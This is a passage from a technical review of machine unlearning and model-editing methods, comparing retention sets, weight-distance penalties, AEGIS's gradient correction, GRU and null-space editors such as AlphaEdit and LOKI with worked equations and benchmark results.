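The projection affects only which examples are selected. The edit trains on the whole example, including any part that overlaps with the forget set, and an example with considerable overlap can still be selected if the rest of it is representative. A developer worried about leakage should therefore also limit $g_x\cdot g_f$. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) offers another possible tool, a model trained to distinguish forget examples from retention examples by their internal representations. Retention examples that such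 a model misclassifies as forget examples would be the first to check.

Strict screening can exclude the neighbours that most need protection, because these are often the examples with the most overlap. RASLIK, an earlier selection method, picks the examples least similar to the unwanted behaviour, but the GRACE paper objects that dissimilar examples are not necessarily useful for preserving a model's abilities. In Amara and colleagues' trial, unrelated concepts failed to prevent distortions in similar animals, which supports that objection.

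The developer can settle doubtful cases by adding one group of neighbours at a time to the retention set, repeating the edit, and testing the model on both the neighbours and the erased material. If the model does better on the neighbours and the erased material does not return, the group can stay. If the erased material starts to return, the developer can remove the group, lower its weight or protect those neighbours by another method.

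## Keeping the weights close to the original

A developer without a suitable retention set still has the original weights. The simplest way to use them is to penalise the distance between the new weights and the originals. This uses no examples, so it cannot bias the model towards a particular sample or reteach it the erased material during the edit. But the penalty also doesn't account for which capabilities matter, so it works only if a small change to the weights does little damage.

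### Why a small change might do little damage

The usual argument comes from calculus. Let $L$ be the loss on everything the model should keep, $\theta_0$ the old weights and $\theta$ the new ones. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, expand $L$ around the old weights and keep the first two terms, which gives

$$|L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)|\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta_0)\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|+\tfrac12\,\|H\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

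Here $\nabla L(\theta_0)$ is the gradient at the old weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The original training brought the gradient close to zero, so a small change to the weights should raise the loss only slightly.

Lee, Mai and colleagues also removed 12 artistic styles and, separately, 12 objects from a version of Stable Diffusion, one at a time. The weights moved further from the originals with every removal, and the model soon lost the ability to draw unrelated things. In other runs, they restarted from the original weights at each new request and removed all the concepts requested so far in a single edit. The distance then hardly grew, and the model kept much more of its unrelated abilities. This correlation doesn't prove that distance caused the damage, but penalising the size of each update also reduced both the drift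 and the loss of unrelated abilities, which supports the idea.

After styles were removed, the penalty and two other general restraints helped the model keep drawing objects, but other styles still deteriorated sharply. The damage was worst for concepts whose names were closest to the erased concept's name in the model's representation of text.

The two-weight model has the same limit. Even the smallest edit that erases the forget input lowers the output for an input that overlaps with it. A distance penalty cannot prevent this, because the edit is already as small as it can be.

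### The trouble with a fixed penalty

The standard penalty for moving away from the original weights $\theta_0$ is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$. Its gradient is $\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)$, so with a learning rate of $\alpha$, the penalty pulls the weights a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the way back to $\theta_0$ at each step. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) compares this pull to keeping the weights inside a ball around the originals.

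The pull never stops, even when it works against the erasure. In the two-weight model, minimising $w_1^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w-(1,1)\|^2$ gives

$$w_1=\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda},\qquad w_2=1$$

With $\lambda=2$, the model's output on the forget input is still half its old value. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces that output further, but it also gives other capabilities less protection in a real model, where the gradients used for erasing are noisy and change many weights at once.

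Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, describe the same difficulty in ordinary training, where the aim is to teach a model a new task without making it worse on other kinds of data. Useful values of $\lambda$ span a wide range, and the best value may differ between layers. They address this by applying the penalty only when a training step would move the weights further from their original values, and by recalculating its strength each time. AEGIS, the erasure method of Li and colleagues, uses nearly the same rule.

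### What AEGIS erases

An edit that targets one word can miss related words. When Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD, an older method, the model's noise predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure".

ESD trains the model to move its predictions away from the original model's prediction for the single word "nudity". AEGIS replaces that word in the target with a learned embedding, a list of numbers like those the model uses to represent words. During the edit, AEGIS adjusts the embedding so that the original model's prediction for it stays close to both the original and the edited model's predictions for the unwanted concept. This is meant to place the target near the centre of the group of related words. In a preliminary test, changing only the target cut the success rate of attacks on ESD from 76.05 to 26.06 per cent.

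The edit also trains on attack prompts as well as the plain name of the concept.

### The protection, step by step

AEGIS's retention loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ the gradient of the retention loss. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Calculate the inner product $\langle g_e,g_r\rangle$.
2. If it is zero or positive, use the erasing gradient $g_e$ unchanged.
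3. If it is negative, the gradients conflict. Replace $g_e$ with

$$\hat g=g_e+\lambda g_r,\qquad \lambda=-\,\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|_2^2}$$

4. Move the weights by $-\alpha\hat g$ and adjust $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction.

The conflict test has a simple geometric meaning. An uncorrected step changes the weights by $-\alpha g_e$, which changes the retention loss by about $-\alpha\langle g_e,g_r\rangle$. If the inner product is negative, the step takes the weights further from the originals. (Niu and colleagues' test for conflict has the opposite sign because they use the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, which erasure raises.)

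Suppose the displacement is $(1,0)$ and the erasing gradient is $(-2,1)$. Their inner product is $-2$, so they conflict, and $\lambda=2\omega$. The table shows the effect of a step with $\alpha=0.1$ from this point, which is at distance 1 from the old weights.

| ω | Corrected gradient | New distance from the old weights | Approximate fall in erasing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 1) | 1.204 | 0.5 |
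| 0.5 | (−1, 1) | 1.105 | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1.005 | 0.1 |

At $\omega=1$ the step is at right angles to the displacement. In general,

$$\langle \hat g,g_r\rangle=(1-\omega)\,\langle g_e,g_r\rangle$$

so at $\omega=1$ the distance no longer increases to first order. It still grows slightly, from 1 to 1.005 in the example, because a straight step along a tangent ends just outside the circle. Over many steps these small increases can add up.

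As the last column shows, a full correction removes four fifths of the progress on erasure in this example, because most of the uncorrected step moved the weights away from their original values.

### Which gradient gives way

Li and colleagues' formula for AEGIS adds a multiple of the displacement to the erasing gradient, which cancels part of that gradient. In their abstract, they instead describe AEGIS as removing the harmful part of the retention update when it opposes the erasure.

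Removing the opposing part from the retention gradient $(1,0)$ would leave $(0.2,0.4)$. Adding this to the erasing gradient gives $(-1.8,1.4)$, which keeps the whole fall of 0.5 in the erasing loss but moves the weights 1.188 from their original values, almost as far as with no protection. By contrast, AEGIS's formula reduces erasure to keep the weights close to the original. Huang and colleagues use the same formula and state that they project the gradient of the main task.

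They tested it by training an image classifier on photographs and measuring its accuracy on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy on these was 34.5 per cent after ordinary training, 36.2 with a fixed distance penalty and 38.0 with the conflict-based correction. Accuracy on photographs stayed at about 82 per cent throughout. This is evidence that staying close to the old weights can protect abilities outside the training data, and that the correction improves on a fixed penalty, although the experiment trained the model on a new task rather than removing knowledge from it.

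### The first step and the changing strength

At the first step, the weights have not moved, so the displacement and the inner product are both zero. AEGIS therefore uses the plain erasing gradient at this step, with no protection.

$\omega$ has to start low because a full correction can cancel the second step. With plain gradient descent, the displacement after one step is $-\alpha$ times the first erasing gradient. If the next erasing gradient points the same way as the first, it opposes the displacement, and a full correction ($\omega=1$) cancels that gradient. In the two-weight model, every erasing gradient lies along the first weight, so an edit with $\omega=1$ would stop after one step. Gradients in a diffusion model vary much more, so the edit can continue, but a strong correction at the start still slows it.

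AEGIS therefore starts with $\omega=0$. At later steps, it compares the new erasing gradient with the previous gradient's component along the displacement. If the new gradient opposes that component, removing the component helped the erasure, and $\omega$ rises by 0.1. If the two point the same way, $\omega$ falls by 0.1. Li and colleagues describe $\omega$ as increasing gradually, but under this rule it could go from 0 to 1 in ten of the edit's 1,000 steps, and it could also fall.

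### Results on Stable Diffusion

After Li and colleagues erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, attacks with the tool UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45 per cent of the time. Two other attack tools succeeded 12.06 and 3.52 per cent of the time. The images became slightly worse, with FID rising from 16.70 to 17.43 and the CLIP score falling from 0.311 to 0.303. Four of the ten rival methods had a better FID, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against each of those four at least 64 per cent of the time.

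The results for other concepts are less even.

| Erased concept | Attack success (UnlearnDiffAtk) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Nudity | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 17.25 | 0.310 |
| Church | 6% | 19.06 | 0.305 |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 19.84 | 0.306 |
| Parachute | 16% | 17.78 | 0.301 |
| Tench (a fish) | 6% | 17.26 | 0.303 |

For "church", six other methods had a lower FID than AEGIS, with the best at 16.49. Attacks succeeded against those six between 52 and 96 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for AEGIS, so they preserved image quality better partly because they erased less. SH, the only method that matched AEGIS's attack success rate, had an FID of 68.02. AEGIS therefore offers a good compromise between erasure and image quality on this concept. Li and colleagues say the FID for garbage trucks, parachutes and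 tench stayed within 2 per cent of the original model's, but their own figures show increases of 19, 6 and 3 per cent.

The erasure was also weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where attacks succeeded 26.76 per cent of the time for "nudity", 28 per cent for Van Gogh and 16 per cent for "church". Li and colleagues suggest that this model's different text encoder and training data make its concepts harder to separate.

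All the FID and CLIP scores come from 10,000 images that each model generated from COCO captions. The captions describe everyday scenes, so the scores cannot show whether a model still draws swimwear or classical sculpture properly after "nudity" is removed. Averaging over so many images can also hide severe damage to a few subjects. Lee, Mai and colleagues found the worst damage in concepts closely related to the removed one, and this test hardly covers those.

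### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues removed or changed one part of AEGIS at a time and erased "nudity" again.

| Version | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| COCO retention set instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| No conflict-based correction | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| Correction fixed at ω = 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |
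| No learned erasure target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |

The learned erasure target accounts for most of AEGIS's resistance to attacks. Without it, image quality stays almost the same but more than half the attacks succeed. Comparing AEGIS with older methods therefore tests its erasure target as much as its protection.

The second row isolates the choice between a weight penalty and a retention set. The penalty did better on all three measures, but the differences are small. The attack rates correspond to 12 successes in 142 prompts and 14 in 141. Complete AEGIS has a CLIP score of 0.303 in the main results and 0.305 here, so even the same method can score slightly differently. The retention set did worse on image quality despite having an advantage, since the test images also came from COCO captions. But the experiment used only one retention set and one concept, and it doesn't show how the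 penalty would compare with a set of carefully chosen neighbours.

In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues gave the learned target to AdvUnlearn, which protects the model with a retention set. The attack success rate was 5.63 per cent, lower than for complete AEGIS. They give no image scores for this combination, so its effect on image quality is unknown.

Removing the conflict-based correction made both erasure and image quality worse. This is surprising because a penalty that is too strong should still preserve the images, and one that is too weak should still allow thorough erasure. The fixed penalty may have kept opposing the erasing gradient without converging, or its weight may have been poorly chosen. Separating the benefit of the correction from the effect of tuning would require testing several fixed weights.

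Fixing $\omega$ at 1 gave the expected exchange. Images improved slightly, and attacks succeeded more often.

### What the theorems establish

Li and colleagues support the correction with two theorems. For the first, they assume that the erasing loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and that the learning rate is small enough. They conclude that the edit either reaches a minimum of the erasing loss or stops where the erasing gradient and the displacement point in exactly opposite directions.

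The loss of a diffusion model is not convex, as they acknowledge in an appendix, where they offer the theorems as guidance for design. A weaker result holds without convexity. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients, a corrected step lowers the erasing loss by approximately

$$\alpha\,\|g_e\|_2^2\,(1-\omega\cos^2\phi)$$

This is never negative, so the correction can slow a small erasing step or stop it, but cannot reverse it.

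Li and colleagues call the stopping point degenerate. In practice, with $\omega=1$, it is the point where any further erasure would require moving away from the old weights. The protection then blocks the edit, whether or not the concept has been erased.

The second theorem compares the retention loss after a corrected step with the loss after an uncorrected one. It requires

$$\ell\;\ge\;L\,\frac{\|g_e-g_r\|_2^2}{\|g_e+g_r\|_2^2}$$

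where $L$ and $\ell$ are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the retention loss, with $\ell<L$. When the gradients conflict, the fraction is always greater than 1. In the worked example it is 5. The condition then demands that $\ell$ exceed $L$, which contradicts the assumption, so the theorem covers none of the steps at which the correction acts.

Its conclusion is still true for plain gradient descent, because the correction reduces movement away from the old weights and does not affect movement perpendicular to that direction. However, the retention loss here is only the distance from the old weights, so neither theorem shows that the model will draw other subjects well.

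### Two further assumptions

The penalty treats every weight equally. Suppose the loss on other subjects has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 0.01 along another, and a gradient of zero. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by $\tfrac12\cdot100\cdot0.1^2=0.5$. Moving the second by 1 raises it by only 0.005, a hundredth as much. Yet the penalty for the second move is a hundred times larger, because it grows with the square of the distance.

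A developer could penalize changes to important weights more heavily, as some methods for teaching a model successive tasks do. Estimating which weights are important requires data, or statistics stored from earlier data. Null-space projection also uses such statistics, to find directions in weight space where a change has little effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs.

The geometry also holds only if the weights move along the corrected gradient. Li and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. If the displacement from the original weights is $(1,1)$ and the corrected gradient is $(-1,1)$, the two are at right angles. But if Adam gives the second weight a tenth of the first one's step size, the weights move along $(1,-0.1)$, and their distance from the originals grows to first order.

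AEGIS's guarantee about distance from the original weights is exact only for plain gradient descent. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for language models by measuring right angles with the optimiser's own scaling of the weights, although its method protects retained examples rather than closeness to the original weights.

### GRU and correction with retained data

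Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, correct erasing gradients in language models with almost the same formula. The difference lies in the second gradient. GRU uses $\bar g_r$, the gradient of the ordinary loss on a retention set:

$$\tilde g=g_e+\frac{\max(-\langle g_e,\bar g_r\rangle,\,0)}{\|\bar g_r\|^2}\,\bar g_r$$

GRU makes the smallest change to the erasing gradient that prevents it, to first order, from raising the retention loss. It always applies this correction at full strength, equivalent to $\omega=1$ in AEGIS. Because the correction is based on the retention loss, GRU protects performance on actual examples, whereas AEGIS keeps the weights close to their old values and relies on that closeness to preserve performance.

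GRU needs a new batch of retention examples at every step. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, so GRU averages it with the gradients from earlier steps and also limits the length of the corrected gradient. The batches have to represent what the developer wants to keep. Wang and colleagues point out that the retained authors in TOFU are a poor sample of the humanities, the sciences and general knowledge.

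The correction can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues removed knowledge of 5 per cent of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset from Llama 2 7B. They then scored the result against a retrained reference model, where 0 means no detectable difference and lower scores mean a larger one. Plain gradient ascent scored −16.93, and gradient ascent with GRU scored −3.52.

They also built TRU, a version without a retention set. It trains the model briefly on part of the forget set, records the resulting change in the weights, and corrects that change using the gradient on the rest of the forget set. It then subtracts the average of these changes from the original weights. The table compares TRU with two other methods that use only the forget set.

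| Llama 2 7B, 10% of authors removed | Closeness to the retrained reference | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −48.59 | 0.63 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Gradient ascent | −14.37 | 0.00 |
| NPO | −8.70 | 0.29 |
| TRU | −4.92 | 0.47 |

TRU kept more utility than NPO but still lost a quarter of the original model's utility. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRU depends critically on the quality of the retained data and that TRU only partly solves this problem.

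A correction based on an average gradient can also let some retained examples get worse while others improve. Zhou and colleagues instead remove the part of the erasing gradient that lies in the space spanned by the individual retention gradients in a batch. They tested this with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, by removing knowledge of 5 per cent of TOFU's authors from a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights. Adding the correction raised a score for how readily the model reproduced retained text from 0.61 to 0.80, and lowered the same score for the forget set from 0.25 to 0.11. With ordinary NPO on the same model and task, however, the correction made both scores and overall utility slightly worse.

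Strong protection of other capabilities can also undo much of the erasure. On WMDP's hazardous cybersecurity questions, a weighted form of gradient ascent reduced accuracy from 44.5 to 24.6 per cent, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 25.5 per cent, close to guessing. With Zhou and colleagues' correction, MMLU accuracy was 55.0 per cent, but accuracy on the hazardous questions was 38.2 per cent.

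Patel and Qiu's *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* reduces gradient conflict without projection. It takes a trial step that lowers the retention loss, then calculates the erasing loss at the resulting weights. To first order, this rewards agreement between the two gradients, so training tends towards weights where they conflict less. The method also needs a retention set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, Patel and Qiu removed the influence of a random tenth of the training images from a classifier. Its scores differed from the retrained reference's by 0.89 points on average, compared with 1.62 for SH, which projects gradients.

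### When to use a weight penalty, and how to set its strength

A penalty on weight distance suits a developer who has no trustworthy retention set and mainly wants to protect subjects far from the target. It also needs fairly little compute. On one graphics card, AEGIS took 2.0 hours, compared with 5.4 for the fast version of AdvUnlearn. The penalty requires keeping a copy of the original weights in memory, but a developer can avoid this by training a small set of added weights and penalising their distance from zero, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

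If close neighbours of the removed knowledge matter and the developer can list them, using examples of them protects them more directly. The case for AEGIS is weaker still for language models, because Li and colleagues tested it only on image generators. GRU is the better-tested choice when good retained data is available.

When a developer edits a model repeatedly and each edit penalises only the distance from the previous version, many small changes can add up to a large one. The developer should therefore also track the distance from the original weights.

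If the penalty is too strong, the concept stays in the model. The erasing loss stops falling early, the attack success rate stays high, and FID and CLIP scores remain close to the original model's. If the penalty is too weak, the concept disappears, but the weights keep moving away from their original values, FID rises and the CLIP score falls. Staying close to the original weights might also make the erased concept easier to relearn, which requires a separate test.

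In AEGIS, the developer controls the strength of the correction through $\mu$, the amount by which $\omega$ changes at each step. Li and colleagues tried eight values from 0.01 to 100 and chose 0.1. Since $\omega$ must stay between 0 and 1, any $\mu$ of 1 or more switches the correction fully on or off, so their four largest values are equivalent and only values below 1 are useful for tuning. If erasure is weak, the developer can lower $\mu$ to delay the correction, or cap $\omega$ below 1 so that the weights can still move somewhat away from their old values throughout the edit.

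## Confining the edit to directions the model does not use

Some changes to a weight matrix, however large, do not affect its outputs for the inputs it normally receives. A developer who can find such changes does not have to keep the edit small. Several methods for editing language models use linear algebra to find them. These methods use no retention set during the edit, but most depend on statistics from a large body of text.

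Researchers designed most of these methods to replace outdated facts, so most of the evidence concerns replacement. A developer can also use them to remove a fact by replacing it with a refusal or an empty answer, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with two matrices and a simple non-linear function between them. For each token, the first matrix and the function produce a list of numbers $k$, called the key. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value, $v=Wk$, which the layer adds to its representation of the text. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) treat this mapping as a memory in which the key stands for a subject and a relation, such as "the capital of France", and the value for the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a key has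 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096.

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of everything the model should keep, and let $V_0=WK_0$ be their values. An edit that adds $\Delta$ to $W$ gives

$$(W+\Delta)K_0=V_0+\Delta K_0$$

The layer returns exactly the old values for the preserved keys if $\Delta K_0=0$, meaning that every row of $\Delta$ is at right angles to every preserved key. To guarantee this, we can replace $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, where $P$ is a projection matrix that removes whatever lies along the preserved keys. Since $PK_0=0$, $\Delta PK_0=0$ for any $\Delta$.

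The price depends on how much the new key overlaps with the preserved ones. To change the value of a key $k_1$ by $r$, the smallest permitted edit is

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(Pk_1)^\top}{\|Pk_1\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta\|=\frac{\|r\|}{\|Pk_1\|}$$

The edit grows as $Pk_1$ shrinks. If $k_1$ is a linear combination of preserved keys, then $Pk_1=0$ and no permitted edit can change the value associated with $k_1$.

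In the earlier two-weight model, preserving the input $(0.6,0.8)$ means the edit can change the weights only along $(0.8,-0.6)$. Erasing $(1,0)$ then gives the weights $(0,1.75)$. Requiring the output on the retained input to stay exactly the same gives the same weights, so the damage to the unlisted input $(0,1)$ is also the same. Null-space editing therefore protects only what $K_0$ covers, as a retention set does.

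### MEMIT's penalty and AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT edits a few early layers, usually layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. It first searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer, and then changes $W$ so that the fact's key produces that value. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, write its objective as

$$\min_\Delta\;\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda_1\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and target values of the new facts. The solution needs no gradient descent:

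$$\Delta=R_1K_1^\top\big(\lambda_1K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1},\qquad R_1=V_1-WK_1$$

The edit depends on the old keys only through $K_0K_0^\top$, their uncentred covariance matrix, so a developer can compute this matrix once and discard the text. For a single new key, the rows of the edit point along $(K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}k_1$, which makes the edit smaller in directions that ordinary text uses heavily than in those it seldom uses.

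AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a projection. It breaks $K_0K_0^\top$ down into perpendicular directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the preserved keys use it. It then builds $P$ from the directions whose number is below a cutoff, usually 0.02, and solves

$$\Delta=R_1K_1^\top P\big(\lambda_2 I+K_1K_1^\top P\big)^{-1}$$

Here $\lambda_2$ penalises the size of the edit. For a series of edits, AlphaEdit also adds the keys of earlier edits to the matrix in brackets, so that a new edit disturbs the earlier ones less.

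AEGIS also projects, but it compares the erasing gradient with the distance the weights have moved and uses no information about inputs.

Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit have a hidden retention set, the Wikipedia text that developers run through the model to estimate $K_0K_0^\top$, typically 100,000 samples. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) estimates that this takes about 56 hours on one A100 graphics card for all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. Based on its figures for single layers, the usual five layers would take about five hours. Every new model needs its own run. If Wikipedia covers a subject thinly, the statistics may also mark directions as free to edit that the model uses for that subject.

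### Damage that accumulates

With enough text, the preserved keys use every direction at least a little. The true null space then contains only zero, and no edit satisfies $\Delta K_0=0$ exactly. This is why AlphaEdit needs a cutoff, and why its protection is approximate. If $\tau$ is the cutoff, an edit inside the permitted space can change the preserved values by up to

$$\|\Delta K_0\|\le\sqrt{\tau}\,\|\Delta\|$$

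Suppose the preserved keys use one direction with strength 100 and another with strength 0.01. A cutoff of 0.02 allows edits along the second. An edit of length 1 along that direction changes the preserved values by $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. If a hundred such edits change the values in the same direction, the total change is 10.

Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. It grew steadily and often exceeded the leakage from MEMIT, which has no guarantee of exact preservation. They then ran up to 10,000 edits, one at a time, on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones. In the table, specificity is the share of questions about unrelated facts for which the model ranks the right answer first. Specificity was about 22 per cent before any edit.

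| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | New facts learned after 300 / 5,000 / 10,000 edits | Specificity after 300 / 5,000 / 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0 | 21.5 / 14.4 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 / 0 / 0 | 19.4 / 0 / 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 | 19.0 / 15.1 / 10.2 |

AlphaEdit broke the model before MEMIT did, but this result depends on the model. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, AlphaEdit still inserted 82.6 per cent of the facts after 10,000 edits, while MEMIT inserted only 27.2 per cent.

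BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues' method, keeps the projection but restores MEMIT's penalty on $K_0$ to limit the leakage. It also recalculates the projection about every 1,000 edits to cover the facts edited so far. Removing either part made Llama 3 collapse within 5,000 edits. Even with both parts, specificity fell by more than half over 10,000 edits.

Protecting earlier edits also protected general abilities. After 2,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 scored 59.8 on MMLU with this protection and 10.0 without it. Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that accounting for past keys keeps the total change to the weights smaller when successive edits do not oppose each other. This is because new edits then avoid pushing the weights repeatedly in the same directions.

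The explanation relies on edits having distinct keys, which they usually do when each edit concerns a different subject. Removing a person from a model means editing many facts about one subject, and Liu and colleagues say their method has difficulty with this. When they made edits share keys by attaching each one to the last word of the prompt (often "is"), only 54.7 per cent of the new facts were successfully stored after 300 edits, compared with 96.8 per cent when they attached each edit to its subject.

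### What does the preserving

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, question whether AlphaEdit's projection protects much. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen of a layer's directions exceed the usual cutoff. The projection removes those from the edit but leaves it free to use the other 14,300 or so, so most edits hardly change. Yang and colleagues turned off the projection, kept the penalty on the size of the edit, and made about 1,000 edits in batches of 100. Scores for the new facts, their paraphrases and neighbouring facts were nearly the same with and without the projection over most of the range of penalties they tried.

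Changing the penalty had a much larger effect. At $\lambda_2=10^{-5}$, the edits grew by many orders of magnitude and the scores collapsed. At $10^{-3}$ and above, the edits stayed bounded, and between $10^{-3}$ and 1 the average of the three scores varied by only 0.8 points on Llama 3 and 1.6 on Qwen 2.5. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly by keeping the edits from growing too large.

Lowering the cutoff made the projection remove more directions. This protected neighbouring facts better, but the model learned fewer new facts because the removed directions also carried part of the new facts' keys.

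These findings fit with Liu and colleagues' measurements. A projection that allows edits along nearly every direction also allows them along thousands that the model uses weakly on ordinary text, and small disturbances along those directions can add up.

FisherEdit drops the projection and penalises a change to each weight in proportion to that weight's importance:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

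$F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to weight $W_{ij}$, estimated from 1,000 MMLU questions. Using $F_{ij}$ gives a weighted version of the distance penalty, which otherwise treats all weights alike. Llama 3 still ranked the right answer above the inserted one for 75.7 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts, compared with 72.2 per cent when every weight had the same importance.

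FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is less certain. It scored 75.7 against AlphaEdit's 73.3 in one run, but over three runs with the edits in different orders, the averages were 73.9 and 73.8. FisherEdit did better on paraphrases in those three runs, at 92.7 against 90.2. Its clearest benefit is faster preparation, which took 18 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit on the same graphics card. An estimate from 50 questions gave similar scores. The MMLU questions are another hidden retention set, though a small one.

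### An independent check of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. After editing, Llama 3 8B preferred the new fact in 99.3 per cent of cases, close to the published 98.9. Its score on neighbouring facts was 69.0 per cent, also close to the published 67.9. That score was 89.5 before editing, so AlphaEdit lowered it by more than 20 percentage points even in the original experimental setup.

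They could not reproduce the scores for generated text. The published consistency score, which compares the model's writing about an edited subject with reference text, was 32.4. They measured 3.4 and found that the edited models wrote incoherently. A fault in the text-generation code was partly responsible, but fixing it did not restore the scores after editing. The other measures compare the probabilities of set answers, so they would not detect this kind of damage.

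AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen 2.5 3B, where the score for neighbouring facts fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which both answered fewer than 1 per cent of questions correctly on the question-answering benchmark ZsRE after editing. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a difference in how these models arrange their matrices and rescale each layer's output. But Phi-3 scored only 2.2 per cent before editing, so its result may also reflect a problem with the test.

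At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new fact about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent and Llama 3 8B was at 69.4 per cent. Further editing is unlikely to repair a broken model, and Liu and colleagues found GPT-J at 95.9 per cent after 5,000 edits, so GPT-J's dip at that point may be a testing error. Llama 3's decline is better supported, because it also did worse on general tests. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000.

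### LOKI and the null space of the weights

LOKI, by Eskandar and colleagues, uses the matrix $W$ itself instead of the text statistics. It looks for directions $u$ with $Wu=0$. These always exist because $W$ has more columns than rows. In Llama 3 8B, at least $14{,}336-4{,}096=10{,}240$ of them are linearly independent.

1. Run the fact through the model with several different openings, and score every layer by how closely its keys are related to the output of the last layer's feed-forward network and how weakly they are related to the input. Select the layers with the highest scores (three in the ZsRE tests).
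2. Decompose $W$ in each selected layer, and collect the directions to which it gives zero. Keep 1,000 to 3,000 of them as the columns of a matrix $\bar V$, and set $P=\bar V\bar V^\top$.
3. Train the layer on the new answer for 25 to 30 steps. Multiply each gradient by $P$, and shrink the edit if it exceeds a set length.

The loss in step 3 also includes a KL term that keeps the model's predictions for a short general prompt about the subject close to the original ones. LOKI therefore uses some of the model's own outputs as a reference, but no earlier data. An edit took 17.6 seconds on average, compared with 20.2 for AlphaEdit, excluding AlphaEdit's preparation time.

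The table shows locality, the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. The SelfCheckGPT edits correct false sentences in biographies, and the Temporal edits add descriptions of people and things that became known recently.

| Benchmark and model | Edits | AlphaEdit | LOKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ZsRE, Llama 3 8B | 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
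| ZsRE, Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3 8B | 100 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3 8B | 600 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Temporal, GPT-J | 10 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Temporal, GPT-J | 75 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

LOKI's advantage appears in long series of edits. On Temporal, AlphaEdit preserved far more than LOKI. Most of that gap had appeared by the tenth edit, so the accumulation of edits does not explain it. LOKI did learn the new descriptions more reliably on Temporal, scoring 0.98 against AlphaEdit's 0.87 after 75 edits.

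Two details of the ZsRE comparison favour LOKI. Eskandar and colleagues ran AlphaEdit one edit at a time, although its original tests used batches of 100. They also chose LOKI's settings for ZsRE by trying several on Llama 3 8B, and they do not mention using separate data for this search, although they do for the other benchmarks.

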